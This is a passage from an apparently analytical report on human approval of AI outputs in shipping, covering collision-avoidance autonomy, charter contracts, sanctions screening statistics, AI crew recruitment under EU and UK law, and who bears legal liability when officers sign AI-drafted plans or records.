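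Officers make different mistakes on different ships, but if one version of a collision-avoidance system misjudges tugs with long tows, it will do so on every ship that uses it. An officer's ability to refuse a manoeuvre is therefore more valuable than one would estimate from how often officers catch errors on average.

These arguments mostly apply to different stages of the same encounter. When several minutes remain, asking the officer has almost no drawback, keeps her in practice, and gives her a chance to see the tow. In the last minute, her consent comes too late to help, and it is hard to defend a system that has done nothing because she didn't answer. It is therefore better for the system to ask her early and to act without her approval in the last minute, within limits that the master has approved, on ships where the flag state allows it.

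The published trials don't show whether any system is proven enough for the second part. A company could collect better evidence by running the system silently, with the officer navigating as usual while the software records what it would have done. Twenty ships with five close encounters a day each would produce 3,000 comparisons in a month. If experienced navigators reviewed them all and found no dangerous proposals, the rate of such proposals would probably be below 0.1%, provided that the reviewers missed nothing and the encounters were varied enough. The recordings couldn't show how other ships would have responded to a turn that nobody made, so the first live trials should still take place in open water, with an officer watching.

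## Contracts, screening and crewing decisions in the shore office

Office staff rarely have to decide within a minute, as a ship's officer may when another ship turns unexpectedly. A chartering manager, who hires ships or finds cargoes for them, usually has hours to read a draft. Ashore, time pressure matters less than whether an AI output leaves the company or binds it. Suppose software estimates that a ship will arrive on Thursday. Anyone who spots a mistake can correct it while the estimate is only in an internal planning sheet, but once a charterer has used the estimate to book a berth and forty trucks, a correction won't recover the charterer's money.

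Some outputs commit the company even though they are never sent outside it, and they need human approval as much as an outgoing contract does. Colleagues feel free to hire a ship once a screening program marks it as clear, and an applicant loses the job when a recruitment program drops the application, even if nobody sends a rejection letter.

### Charter parties and drafted clauses

Nobody needs to approve a list of warnings about a charter party, because it stays inside the company. Marcura developed its review tool, CP Optimiser, with Tomini Chartering, and The Maritime Executive presents the tool as an example of AI sharing experience among colleagues. Three quarters of respondents to the Thetius and Marcura survey said AI helps less experienced colleagues become effective faster.

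Agreeing to the contract is the approval step, and by then the reviewer may have read only the clauses that the tool marked. An experienced manager might notice that a charter for a winter voyage to the Baltic doesn't mention ice, but someone who learned the job from the tool's warnings might not, because when a clause is missing there is no text for the tool to mark. A junior colleague can work through the warnings, but whoever agrees to the contract should read all the negotiated additions and compare the whole contract with a list of what that trade normally needs.

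Clauses drafted by AI are riskier because the software's wording becomes part of the contract. In 2026, BIMCO surveyed the members of its Documentary Committee, which reviews its standard contracts. Only 20% said their organisations used AI tools for contract work, but 70% expected to within three to five years. A quarter had come across clauses that AI had drafted in place of established wording. The committee has just over 90 members, so that quarter is at most about two dozen people, and they could only report the AI clauses they recognised. BIMCO publishes standard contracts, so it has an interest in people preferring them to AI drafts.

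The easiest way to check a clause is to try it on an invented voyage. Suppose an AI drafts this: "Charterers shall pay $20,000 per day for waiting time exceeding 48 hours." The ship anchors off the port, waits six days for a berth, then waits another day alongside before loading starts. If the 48 hours begin when the ship anchors, the charterer owes for five days, or $100,000. If they begin when it reaches the berth, the charterer owes nothing. The draft omits the starting point, and a reviewer who checks only for grammatical or legal errors could easily miss the omission.

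Established wording avoids some of these gaps, provided the document actually contains it. Under BIMCO's Contract Authenticity Clause, the party that issues the final version for signature warrants that the document is an authentic BIMCO template from an authorised source and that "all modifications to it are clearly visible". The clause defines such a template as a BIMCO-approved standard contract in an editable electronic format. BIMCO also offers a free tool that checks whether a PDF from its SmartCon platform is genuine.

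If a company lets a language model assemble the final version, and the model retypes a standard form and changes "and" to "or" in one line without marking the change, the company has given a false warranty, even if nobody there knew. A manager is unlikely to find one altered word in thirty familiar pages. An ordinary file-comparison program will find it in seconds, so the company should run one against the original template before anybody signs. The model should add clauses only as visible amendments. The warranty covers only where the form came from and whether changes are visible, so the badly drafted waiting-time clause would still comply with it.

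### Messages that conclude a deal

A company can be bound before it signs a formal charter party. In *Golden Ocean v Salgaocar* (2012), the English Court of Appeal held that a chain of emails could form a written guarantee of a charterer's obligations, and that a broker's first name typed at the end of an email counted as a signature. Many charters are subject to English law, and brokers negotiate most of the terms in emails like these.

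Negotiators protect themselves with conditions called subjects. In *The Newcastle Express* (2022), the same court held that no charter existed because the charterer had never lifted a subject requiring approval from the cargo's shippers and receivers. Lifting the last subject can therefore conclude the deal. On a 60-day charter at $15,000 a day, a two-word message, "subjects lifted", can commit the charterer to $900,000 in hire.

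Length and tone are poor guides to which messages need approval. A filter that held back any email containing "agreed" or "confirmed" would let through "fine with us, please go ahead". Asking a model to judge which messages are binding would catch more of them, but any it missed would still go straight to the other side. It is safer to give the software no way to send messages to brokers or counterparties. It can instead prepare drafts for someone with authority to hire the ship to approve and send.

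Charter offers often expire at a set hour. An AI-drafted acceptance that nobody approves in time should lapse, because the company can usually look for another charter but can't easily get out of one it accepted by mistake. Naming a deputy who can approve drafts when the usual approver is unavailable would make missed deals less common.

A message can cost a company money even if it doesn't conclude a contract. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot misinformed him about refunds. A shipping company that lets a chatbot answer customers' questions about free storage time or cancellation fees takes a similar risk. It could limit the chatbot to quoting approved text and pass other questions to staff.

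### Who clears a ship

Governments use sanctions to forbid business with particular ships, companies and people. Before hiring a ship or paying its owner, a company checks the names against official lists. Each ship has an IMO number that stays with the hull when the name changes, so a reviewer can confirm a match on the number quickly. A match on a company's name may be a coincidence. Ownership is harder to check, because under US rules a company is also blocked if sanctioned persons own at least half of it, even if it isn't on any list.

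Commercial tools check ships' behaviour as well as screening lists. Windward's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* describes a product that alerts analysts when a ship stops broadcasting its position ("dark activity") or broadcasts a false one (spoofing). The product also compares cargo documents with the ship's movements. It shows the analyst which signals triggered an alert and how the ship's behaviour differs from normal. Windward acknowledges that automated systems can flag a legitimate ship because it passed near a high-risk region, changed owners or transferred cargo to another ship in an unfamiliar area.

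Vetting is a related check on whether a ship is safe and well run. RightShip's *The Human Factor in the Age of AI* (2025) describes AI agents that read certificates, inspection findings and reports from classification societies and pick out the relevant parts for a vetting team. Another product checks documents as soon as a ship's manager uploads them. RightShip leaves the decision to the customer's staff and keeps a record of what each agent did, which would help someone find out later which pages the software had skipped.

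Both vendors describe a person making the decision, but the customer has to choose that person. The chartering manager who found the ship knows the trade well and can often explain an odd route, but she also wants the deal to go ahead. She should supply the explanation, and a compliance officer whose pay doesn't depend on the charter should decide whether the evidence supports it. The officer should record a reason that someone else could check, such as "same name, different IMO number", rather than a note that would fit any ship, such as "Reviewed, no concerns".

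### 545 alerts and the ships without one

Suppose a company runs 10,000 checks in a year, and 50 of them involve a ship or counterparty it must not deal with. Its tool finds 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table shows average results, so some counts include halves.

| | True cases | Legitimate cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 47.5 | 497.5 | 545 |
| No alert | 2.5 | 9,452.5 | 9,455 |
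| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 47.5 of the 545 alerts are real, or about 9%. The tool is fairly accurate, but legitimate cases outnumber true ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts. In general, if p is the share of true cases, s the share of those that the tool finds, and q the share of legitimate cases it wrongly flags, the chance that an alert is real is:

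s·p / (s·p + q·(1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p. In a trade where one check in 20 is a true case, the same tool's alerts would be right half the time. An analyst who moves from container ships to old tankers should therefore take the same alert much more seriously.

An analyst in the first trade will quickly learn that alerts are usually wrong. The chance that ten in a row are false is about 40%. If she cleared every alert without reading it, she would be right 91% of the time but would let through every true case. If she is careful and stops 80% of the true cases that reach her, she will still wrongly clear 9.5 of them, nearly four times as many as the tool missed. Between the tool's misses and hers, 12 of the 50 true cases will get through.

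The obvious remedy is to make the tool less sensitive. Suppose a new setting cuts false flags from 5% to 1% of legitimate cases, but the tool then finds only 80% of true ones. The number of alerts falls from 545 to about 140, and 29% of them are real. The analyst has more time for each alert, but the number of true cases that never reach her rises from 2.5 to 10. Whether the company is better off depends on how many more of the remaining 40 she now stops, which it can't learn from the alerts alone.

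The main weakness of approving only the alerts is that a person looks at 545 cases and the software alone clears the other 9,455. The company may describe its screening as human-approved, but about 95% of the results had no human approval. Windward recommends human review at points such as charter approval. This is better than reviewing alerts in isolation, as long as the approver also sees ships that raised no alerts.

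Random sampling doesn't help much here because the missed cases are so rare. If the analyst investigated 500 of the ships without alerts, she would have only about a 12% chance of including even one of the 2.5 missed cases. She could instead choose the sample by risk, for example by picking ships that have recently changed both owner and flag, or unusually cheap offers. The selection should use information the tool doesn't, or she would mostly repeat its assessment.

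The company can also test the tool on ships that governments have already sanctioned, giving it only the data available before each listing and counting how many it flags. If it flags 38 out of 40, its true detection rate is probably between about 83% and 99%. This estimate is optimistic for the future, because owners who want to avoid detection will change their methods, and the test leaves out ships that nobody has caught.

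A clearance also goes out of date. A ship may be clear when the company agrees the charter on Monday but on a sanctions list by the time the company pays the first hire on Friday. The software can repeat the check before loading and before each payment, and a new alert should hold the payment until the compliance officer has reviewed the alert.

### Choosing seafarers

A shortlist, like a list of alerts, doesn't show the reviewer what the AI left out. Suppose 400 engineers apply for ten posts, an AI tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 40 applications. She chooses whom to interview, so there is a human decision behind each offer, but the other 360 applicants are rejected without anyone reading their applications.

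A random sample works much better here than it did for sanctions. If 18 of the 360 applications should have been on the shortlist, a sample of 40 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. The recruiter should read the sampled applications before she sees their scores. Sampling can show that the ranking has a problem, but it doesn't find the strong candidates outside the sample. Reading all 360 applications at three minutes each would take 18 hours, which is reasonable for filling ten engineering posts.

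Errors in hiring can also fall on the same people repeatedly. Clyde & Co's *How AI is Reshaping Maritime HR* (2026) mentions screening tools that marked down CVs for references to women's activities or women-only colleges. It warns maritime employers that a tribunal may infer discrimination if they can't explain how an AI-supported decision was made, even when the tool isn't discriminatory. A recruiter who can report only the candidate's score has explained little about how the decision was made.

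The Maritime Labour Convention requires governments to forbid crewing agencies from using lists or other means intended to stop qualified seafarers from finding work. If companies have seldom rehired seafarers who complained about unpaid wages, a model trained on those hiring decisions might rank such people low. This would harm them as much as a blacklist would, even though nobody had written one.

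### Why recruitment tools are high-risk

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI for recruiting or selecting people, such as tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. *Recital 57*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, explains that these systems are classed as high-risk because they can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers.

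The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples that translate easily to crewing:

| Tool | How the Act probably treats it |
|---|---|
| Ranks engineers for a vacancy and leaves the recruiter free to overrule it | High-risk, because the ranking is a main input to the decision |
| Gives applicants a risk score based on their work history and online activity | High-risk |
| Assigns crew to better or worse contracts using ratings of their past behaviour | High-risk, as a tool for managing workers |
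| Checks a certificate against an official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Arranges interview times | Exempt, for the same reason |

A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk class by adding an approval button. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines take the same position and count human involvement only if it helps to show that the tool's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to work a person has already finished. A supplier that relies on such an exemption must still register the system in an EU database, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

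The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU. A US or British company may be directly subject to it when it uses an AI tool to assess candidates based in the EU (Faegre Drinker, 2026). A ship manager in Singapore that uses AI to rank applicants living in Croatia or Poland should assume the same applies to it. A manager based in Greece comes under the Act because of its own location, even if all its applicants live in Manila.

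### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

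- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

For the engineers' applications, this means the recruiter must be able to open a low-ranked application, see what lowered its score, and move the candidate up. She can't do that in practice if the software hides everyone below 40th place. Article 14 doesn't require her to approve each rejection before it takes effect. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A company that wants rejections approved in advance has to make that its own rule.

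The AI Act's mention of automation bias is unusual in legislation, and probably weak. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. They also argue that a duty of awareness is difficult to enforce. A recruiter who has passed a course on automation bias may still have to process 400 applications in an afternoon because her manager wants names that day. Hiding the scores until she has formed her own view of some candidates would probably reduce the bias more than the course does, and giving her a second day would also help.

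None of these oversight duties applies yet. The rules for employment tools were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in Clyde & Co's article from that May. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. According to the amended articles in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for employment tools now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standard on quality management had been published by then and the others were still in development.

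The amendments also leave a large gap for older tools. A recruitment system on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 will fall under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A crewing department could buy a ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the Article 14 protections. It isn't obvious whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change, so a company shouldn't assume that its tool would stay exempt after such a replacement. It can ask for the Article 14 features in its purchase contract now.

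Every company that uses AI, including for contracts and screening, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendments softened this duty and specified that the company doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

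The amount of human involvement doesn't affect whether a ranking tool is high-risk under the AI Act, but it is central to whether Article 22 applies. The article applies if a recruiter only passes on the software's decision, but not if she makes the decision herself. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) summarises the British regulator's test, under which the person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

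By that standard, the 360 engineers whose applications nobody read probably received solely automated decisions. The recruiter had the authority to look at the applications but did not influence the decisions. The company might have described its software as decision support in good faith.

Many employers seem to make this mistake. In 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, contacted 37 employers about their recruitment tools. Most thought they were unlikely to be making solely automated decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 (43%) probably were, according to its *Introduction*. The ICO had picked employers that seemed likely to use such tools, so this share may not hold for employers in general. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

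British law became more permissive on 5 February 2026. Employers in the UK can now make solely automated decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, provided they apply safeguards similar to the old ones. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health, which matters in crewing because seafarers need medical certificates. A company that recruits in both London and Piraeus must follow different rules in each office, even when it uses the same software.

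The European Commission also proposed loosening the EU rule in November 2025, so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that opposed the change, reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft among the member states had dropped it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but the package isn't law, and the existing Article 22 still applies.

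EU rules on automated decisions can also apply when a shipowner outsources the scoring of crew. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a crewing agency that scores engineers for several shipowners may be making automated decisions about those engineers, even if a person at each shipowner signs the final list.

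### Payments, claims letters and safety manuals

Payments need prior consent when the recipient or the bank account is new. Suppose software matches a port agent's invoice for $38,000 to the right ship and finds every charge correct, but a fraudster has broken into the agent's email and changed the account number. Comparing the payment with the invoice would only confirm the false account. The approver should call the agent on a number from the company's own records, and a different employee should enter the new details. For small, regular bills to an account the company has paid before, it may be enough to let the approver veto the payment until the end of the day.

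A claims letter needs approval from a claims handler who has read the documents behind it. A language model might open with "We regret the damage caused by our crew's delay in closing the hatch", which is polite but admits fault. The mutual insurers that cover most shipowners' liabilities generally forbid members to admit fault without their agreement, so the handler may also need the insurer's approval. Letters can also be urgent, because under the rules that govern many sea cargoes, the cargo's owner normally loses the right to sue one year after delivery. A draft request for more time must therefore go to a deputy if the handler is away.

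Crews must follow any change to the safety manual. The ISM Code calls for authorised personnel to review and approve changes to safety management documents, and for the Company to remove obsolete versions promptly. If an AI tool shortens "ventilate and test the tank before entry" to "ventilate or test", someone could follow the new text exactly and suffocate. The reviewer should have done the task described on board, and should see every changed word beside the original. An officer on one ship should try the new procedure before the whole fleet receives it.

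## Who is responsible when a person signs a machine's draft

If someone follows the words "ventilate or test" and suffocates, investigators will soon learn who approved the change to the safety manual. That name alone doesn't settle who had a duty to run the ship safely, whom a court can punish, who pays for the loss, or who is morally to blame. These are separate questions of responsibility, and the table gives the usual answers, which vary between countries.

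| | Must run the ship safely? | Can a court punish them? | Do they pay? | Are they morally to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Yes, for the operation she is in charge of | Yes, if she knowingly signs a false record | Seldom, because her employer or the carrier usually answers for her mistakes | Yes, if she had a fair chance to check and didn't |
| Master | Yes, for the whole ship | Yes, if he knows a record is false or orders someone to falsify it | Seldom, for the same reason | Yes, for errors he could realistically have found or stopped |
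| Company | Yes, through its procedures, staffing and support | Yes, usually with a fine | Often, along with the shipowner | Yes, if it left people no realistic chance to check |
| Software maker | No, but it must supply a safe product | Rarely, for example if it knowingly helps to falsify records | Sometimes, under a contract or product liability law | Yes, if it hid a fault or ignored reports of one |
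| Insurer | No | No | Yes, for liabilities that the policy covers | Seldom, since it has little say in daily work |

The carrier, usually the shipowner or a charterer, is responsible to cargo owners. The Company that manages the ship may be a different business.

### The master's authority and the Company's duty

Under the ISM Code, the Company's safety management system should give the master overriding authority, and the responsibility, to make decisions about safety and pollution prevention. The master can also ask for the Company's help when necessary. The overriding authority reinforces the master's right under SOLAS to reject an unsafe route, and it allows him to order the engineers to stop using a drafting tool. But it covers only decisions, so a wrong tank quantity is still wrong after he verifies it.

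The word "overriding" does not make the master solely responsible. The same Code requires the Company to document the responsibility and authority of everyone who manages, performs or checks safety work, and to support the master. If a master with 126 entries to verify before port asks for help and the Company ignores him, the Company has arguably failed in its own duty, regardless of what he then signs.

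The MASS Code preserves the master's overriding authority even when the master works ashore. Its rule that only one master is responsible at a time establishes who is in command when an AI-drafted plan goes wrong, but not who pays or whom a court may punish. Leite Neves da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the Code deals mainly with operational responsibility and leaves civil liability, criminal liability and the legal treatment of software's conduct to other law. He adds that how governments apply the Code may still shape what the industry considers reasonable. A court deciding whether an owner took enough care could therefore consider the Code, although it is not mandatory.

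### What a prosecutor has to prove

Many of the leading cases on false Oil Record Books are American. The United States generally can't prosecute a foreign ship for pumping oily water into the sea outside US waters, so prosecutors rely on the false book the ship brings into port. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships makes it a felony to break the rules "knowingly".

*United States of America v. Matthaios Fafalios* (Jolly, 2016) describes a chief engineer who feared that rising bilge water would damage his ship's machinery. He had the crew pump the water overboard untreated and left the discharge out of the oil record book. After the ship reached New Orleans, a whistleblower told the Coast Guard. A jury convicted the engineer of failing to maintain the record book, obstruction of justice and witness tampering.

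The appeals court overturned the engineer's record-book conviction, the only one he had appealed. US rules make the master, or whoever else has charge of the ship, responsible for maintaining the book. The engineer's duty was to record and sign the discharge without delay, and he had broken that duty before the ship entered US waters.

Prosecutors can still charge a chief engineer with helping or causing the master's failure. In *United States of America v. Denys Korotkiy* (2024), the appeal judges Mendoza and Smith disagreed about what "maintaining" a record means. Mendoza, writing for the majority, held that a foreign ship must have a book that is accurate "or at least not knowingly inaccurate" when it enters US waters. Four other federal appeals courts had already taken this view. Smith thought maintaining the book meant only preserving it.

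The evidence in *Korotkiy* also shows how an AI tool could hide a false record. The ship's book had listed transfers of about 5.8 gallons of oily bilge water a day, but it listed none between 22 March and 24 May 2022, even though alarm records showed dangerously high bilge water during that period. Then, after a crew member had emailed the Coast Guard, two transfers appeared in the book within a few days, and the alarm records gave no sign that either was needed. A drafting tool that had learned from the older entries could have filled the nine-week gap with plausible quantities, removing one of the inspectors' clues.

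None of these cases involved AI, so applying them to AI drafts takes some inference. The engineer who signs for 4.0 cubic metres instead of 5.6 because the software used the wrong sounding has not knowingly falsified anything if she believes the figure. But if she finds the right sounding on Tuesday and still hasn't corrected the entry when the ship enters San Diego on Friday, her defence is much weaker. The same is true of the master if she tells him and he also leaves the entry alone. Amending it openly is the best protection for both of them.

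US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when someone believes that a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An engineer therefore takes a serious legal risk if she strongly suspects that the tool is wrong and avoids the sounding log for that reason. Skipping the log because she is tired and trusts the tool is careless, but carelessness is not enough for this felony.

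The government argued in *Fafalios* that a chief engineer could deceive the master and neither would be guilty of failing to maintain the book. Jolly thought the example contrived, and pointed out that an engineer who defends a false record to investigators exposes himself to an obstruction charge. With an AI draft, both officers can sign a wrong number without anybody lying. Neither deserves a felony conviction for that, but as a result the threat of prison gives an honest signer little reason to check more carefully.

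Civil penalties could give the signer more reason to check the draft, because the US civil-penalty provision for breaking the pollution rules doesn't include the word "knowingly". For a failure to record an operation, U.S. Coast Guard guidance calls for evidence that the crew failed to record a required entry fully and without delay. An entry with the wrong quantity might meet that test even if everyone believed it was correct.

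A master can commit a crime without writing a false entry himself. In 2013 a US appeals court upheld a master's conviction, according to Winston &amp; Strawn's *Court of Appeals Affirms Master’s Obstruction Conviction* (2013). Prosecutors accused him of having plastic pipes thrown overboard and telling the chief officer to leave them out of the Garbage Record Book. Telling a language model to leave them out would presumably be treated the same way.

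Companies face prosecution too. Lewis Brisbois' *Fourth Circuit Affirms Conviction and Sentencing of Vessel Owner and Operator* reports a 2018 decision upholding the convictions of the owner and the operator of the cargo ship *Ocean Hope* over oily discharges. Under US law, a company can be guilty because of what its employees do and know in the course of their work. Software has no knowledge in this legal sense, so prosecutors would look for a person who knew, such as a superintendent who received three reports of the same drafting error and told the ships to keep signing.

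### A bad passage plan and the shipowner's bill

In a dispute over cargo, a shipowner can lose even when nobody lied and its procedures were good. On 18 May 2011, the container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran onto a shoal outside the marked channel while leaving Xiamen, China. A notice on board warned that many depths were shallower than the chart showed, but the second officer and the master hadn't put the warning on the chart or in the passage plan. The trial judge found that the master, who chose to leave the channel, would most likely have stayed in it if the warning had been on the chart.

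Salvage cost about $9.5 million. The shipowners claimed about $13 million in general average, a system in which the owners of the ship and the cargo share the cost of saving both. About 8% of the cargo owners refused to pay, and the dispute over their share, about $800,000, went to the UK Supreme Court. Lord Hamblen (2021) gave the court's unanimous judgment against the shipowners in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others*.

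The contracts used the Hague Rules, which apply to a large share of sea cargo. The Rules require the carrier to take due care to make the ship seaworthy before and at the start of the voyage, but excuse it for the crew's negligent navigation. The owners argued that drawing up a passage plan is navigation. They also said they had met their duty by providing a competent master, the right charts and proper procedures.

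Hamblen agreed that planning is navigation, but held that the excuse for navigational errors does not cover a failure to take due care to make the ship seaworthy. His test was whether a prudent owner who knew about the defect would have had it fixed before the ship sailed, and he found that such an owner would have had this plan corrected. The owners had entrusted the planning to their officers, so the officers' carelessness counted as the owners' own.

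If software drafts the plan and omits the warning, and the master approves it without noticing, the owner will probably be in the same position. The master's approval would show that the owner had a procedure, but a careless approval would also be the owner's failure to take care. Requiring approval can prevent a grounding, but it doesn't transfer financial liability from the owner to the person who signed.

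The same mistake may have a different legal result after the ship has sailed. If an officer accepts the software's fuel-saving speed and reaches the harbour bar too late in the tide, she has made an error in carrying out the voyage, so the carrier can usually rely on the excuse for negligent navigation. The cargo owners or their insurers then bear their own loss. The carrier would lose the excuse if the officer made the mistake because nobody had trained her to use the software, or because the Company had no proper system for changing a plan at sea.

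The excuse is hard to apply to autonomous ships because it covers the neglect of the "master, mariner, pilot, or the servants of the carrier", and a computer program is not obviously any of these. If the software makes a dangerous turn by itself and no person was careless, the carrier might need a different defence, such as a hidden defect. The *Libra* judgment doesn't deal with this.

Hiring an expert doesn't pass on the duty either. Hamblen relied on *The Muncaster Castle*, a 1961 case in which a fitter at a reputable repair firm left some nuts too loose and seawater damaged the cargo. The carrier was liable even though it had chosen the firm carefully and a visual inspection would not have revealed the fault. But a carrier is not normally liable for a hidden mistake the shipbuilder made before the carrier took over the ship, if careful inspection would not have found it.

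A software supplier could resemble either the repairer or the shipbuilder. If it carelessly installs a faulty update on a ship about to sail, it resembles the repairer, and the carrier would probably be liable for the mistake. If the fault was hidden in the navigation system when the owner took delivery of the ship, the carrier has a better argument that it is not liable.

Waters and Ryan advise shipowners to assume that the strict rule applies to opaque AI systems. A shipowner might argue that nobody could have discovered the fault, but Waters and Ryan expect cargo owners to reply that a careful shipowner would have questioned the supplier and chosen another if the answers were unclear. That reply is strong when a competitor offers a system the shipowner can test properly. It is weaker if every available system is equally opaque, though the cargo owner could still ask why the ship needed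 one.

An owner could also argue that officers were going to check the AI's draft later. English law accepts this kind of argument in some cases. A ship with an open porthole can be seaworthy if the crew can easily reach it and would be expected to close it before water came in. In *Libra*, however, the crew were unlikely to go back to the missing warning after the planning stage. An owner who relies on later checks of an AI draft would need a procedure to ensure that officers carry them out before the ship reaches the danger. Even then, the argument would be hard to reconcile with the rule that the whole plan should be ready before departure.

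### Treating a draft like a trainee's work

The English High Court ruled more directly on AI in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey*, where Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) gave judgment on two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before a court. She held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. They have the same duty when they rely on someone else's research, just as they must answer for relying on a trainee's work.

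In the *Ayinde* case, a junior barrister cited five court decisions that do not exist. She denied using AI to prepare the document, and the court never established where the citations came from, but it still referred her to her regulator. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

In *Al-Haroun*, the case heard alongside it, a solicitor had relied on research that his client did partly with AI tools. A court assistant listed 45 citations in the papers, and 18 of them were to cases that don't exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the application. The court took this as a sign that the solicitor had not meant to deceive anyone, and referred him to his regulator without starting contempt proceedings. Negligence isn't enough for contempt, which requires that the person knew the material was false or had no honest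 belief that it was true.

The ruling applies directly to a shipping company's lawyers when they prepare court papers in England. Applying it to a claims handler, or to an engineer with a drafted log entry, is an inference. The comparison with a trainee works fairly well, because nobody would accept "the cadet wrote it" as a reason for signing an entry unread. But a lawyer can look up a case on a free public website within minutes, while an engineer has no such database for yesterday's tank level. If nobody took a sounding at the right time, even a diligent engineer can't recover the reading later.

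The court also looked beyond the people whose names were on the papers. It found that a paralegal at the law centre was not at fault, because she had passed each problem to her supervisor or the barrister and followed instructions. It found her supervisor's response inadequate and referred him to his regulator. It also said that written guidance alone was insufficient and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical measures. A shipping company that only circulates a memo about checking AI drafts is therefore unlikely to get much credit for it.

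### Claims against the software maker

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the claimant shows it is likely.

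Suppose a defective collision-avoidance system turns a ship hard for no reason, and boiling water scalds the cook. Where the Directive applies, the cook could claim against the maker. The maker could not reduce the cook's compensation by pointing out that an officer should have stopped the turn, although it might recover a share from the Company afterwards. If the injured person is instead the officer who carelessly approved the turn, a court may reduce her compensation.

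The Directive gives the shipowner much less protection. It protects individuals, and it excludes purely financial losses and property used only for professional purposes. It therefore does not cover a dented hull, a ruined commercial cargo or a month without hire. The owner would have to rely on its contract with the supplier or prove negligence. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. If the annual fee is $60,000 and the software causes a grounding as costly as that of *CMA CGM Libra*, the owner could lose millions and recover only $60,000.

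The Directive may not cover drafted text, even when following it injures somebody. The Directive counts software, but not information, as a product. In a 2021 case under the older rules, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of a language model could argue that "ventilate or test" is bad information of the same kind. The victim's family could answer that their complaint is about the software that produced it. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

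The supply contract is therefore the owner's best chance to agree in advance who bears such losses. In *Who's At The Helm*, Ramsden (2026) advises organisations to make sure their contracts allocate liability for errors in the underlying models. An owner with one ship may have little power to negotiate this with a large supplier, but it can at least find out how low the liability cap is before buying.

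### Insurance and management contracts

Most large ships have protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance from a mutual club, which shipowners fund together to cover claims by third parties. Stephenson Harwood's *De risking MASS* reports that the International Group of P&I Clubs has confirmed that its members can share claims from ships at every level of autonomy, including those with nobody on board. Each club will still decide case by case which ships to insure.

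If an operator ashore approves a bad manoeuvre and the ship hits another, the P&I club would normally deal with the other side's claim, subject to its rules, even though the mistake happened in an office. Hull insurance covers the ship's own damage. If the operator is injured at work, employers' liability insurance should cover the claim, because the club does not treat staff in a remote operations centre as seafarers. Insuring the cost of restoring the centre's computers after a hack requires a cyber policy. An owner who assumes that the P&I club covers everything connected with the ship could face large uninsured costs ashore.

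Insurance pays for many honest mistakes, including careless ones. When an owner can't collect general average contributions because it broke the carriage contract, as in *Libra*, its P&I club commonly covers them. But under English insurance law, if the owner knowingly sends a ship to sea in an unseaworthy state, the insurer may not have to pay for a loss caused by that condition. A manager who has read the reports that a route tool omits warnings, and still lets the ship sail on the tool's plan, may therefore put the cover at risk.

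Underwriters can also influence the quality of approval before anything goes wrong. The law firm Stephenson Harwood expects underwriters to look at staffing and training in the remote operations centre, the ship's fallback states, trial results and data logs. A P&I club could also ask how many ships each operator supervises and what share of planted errors the operators catch.

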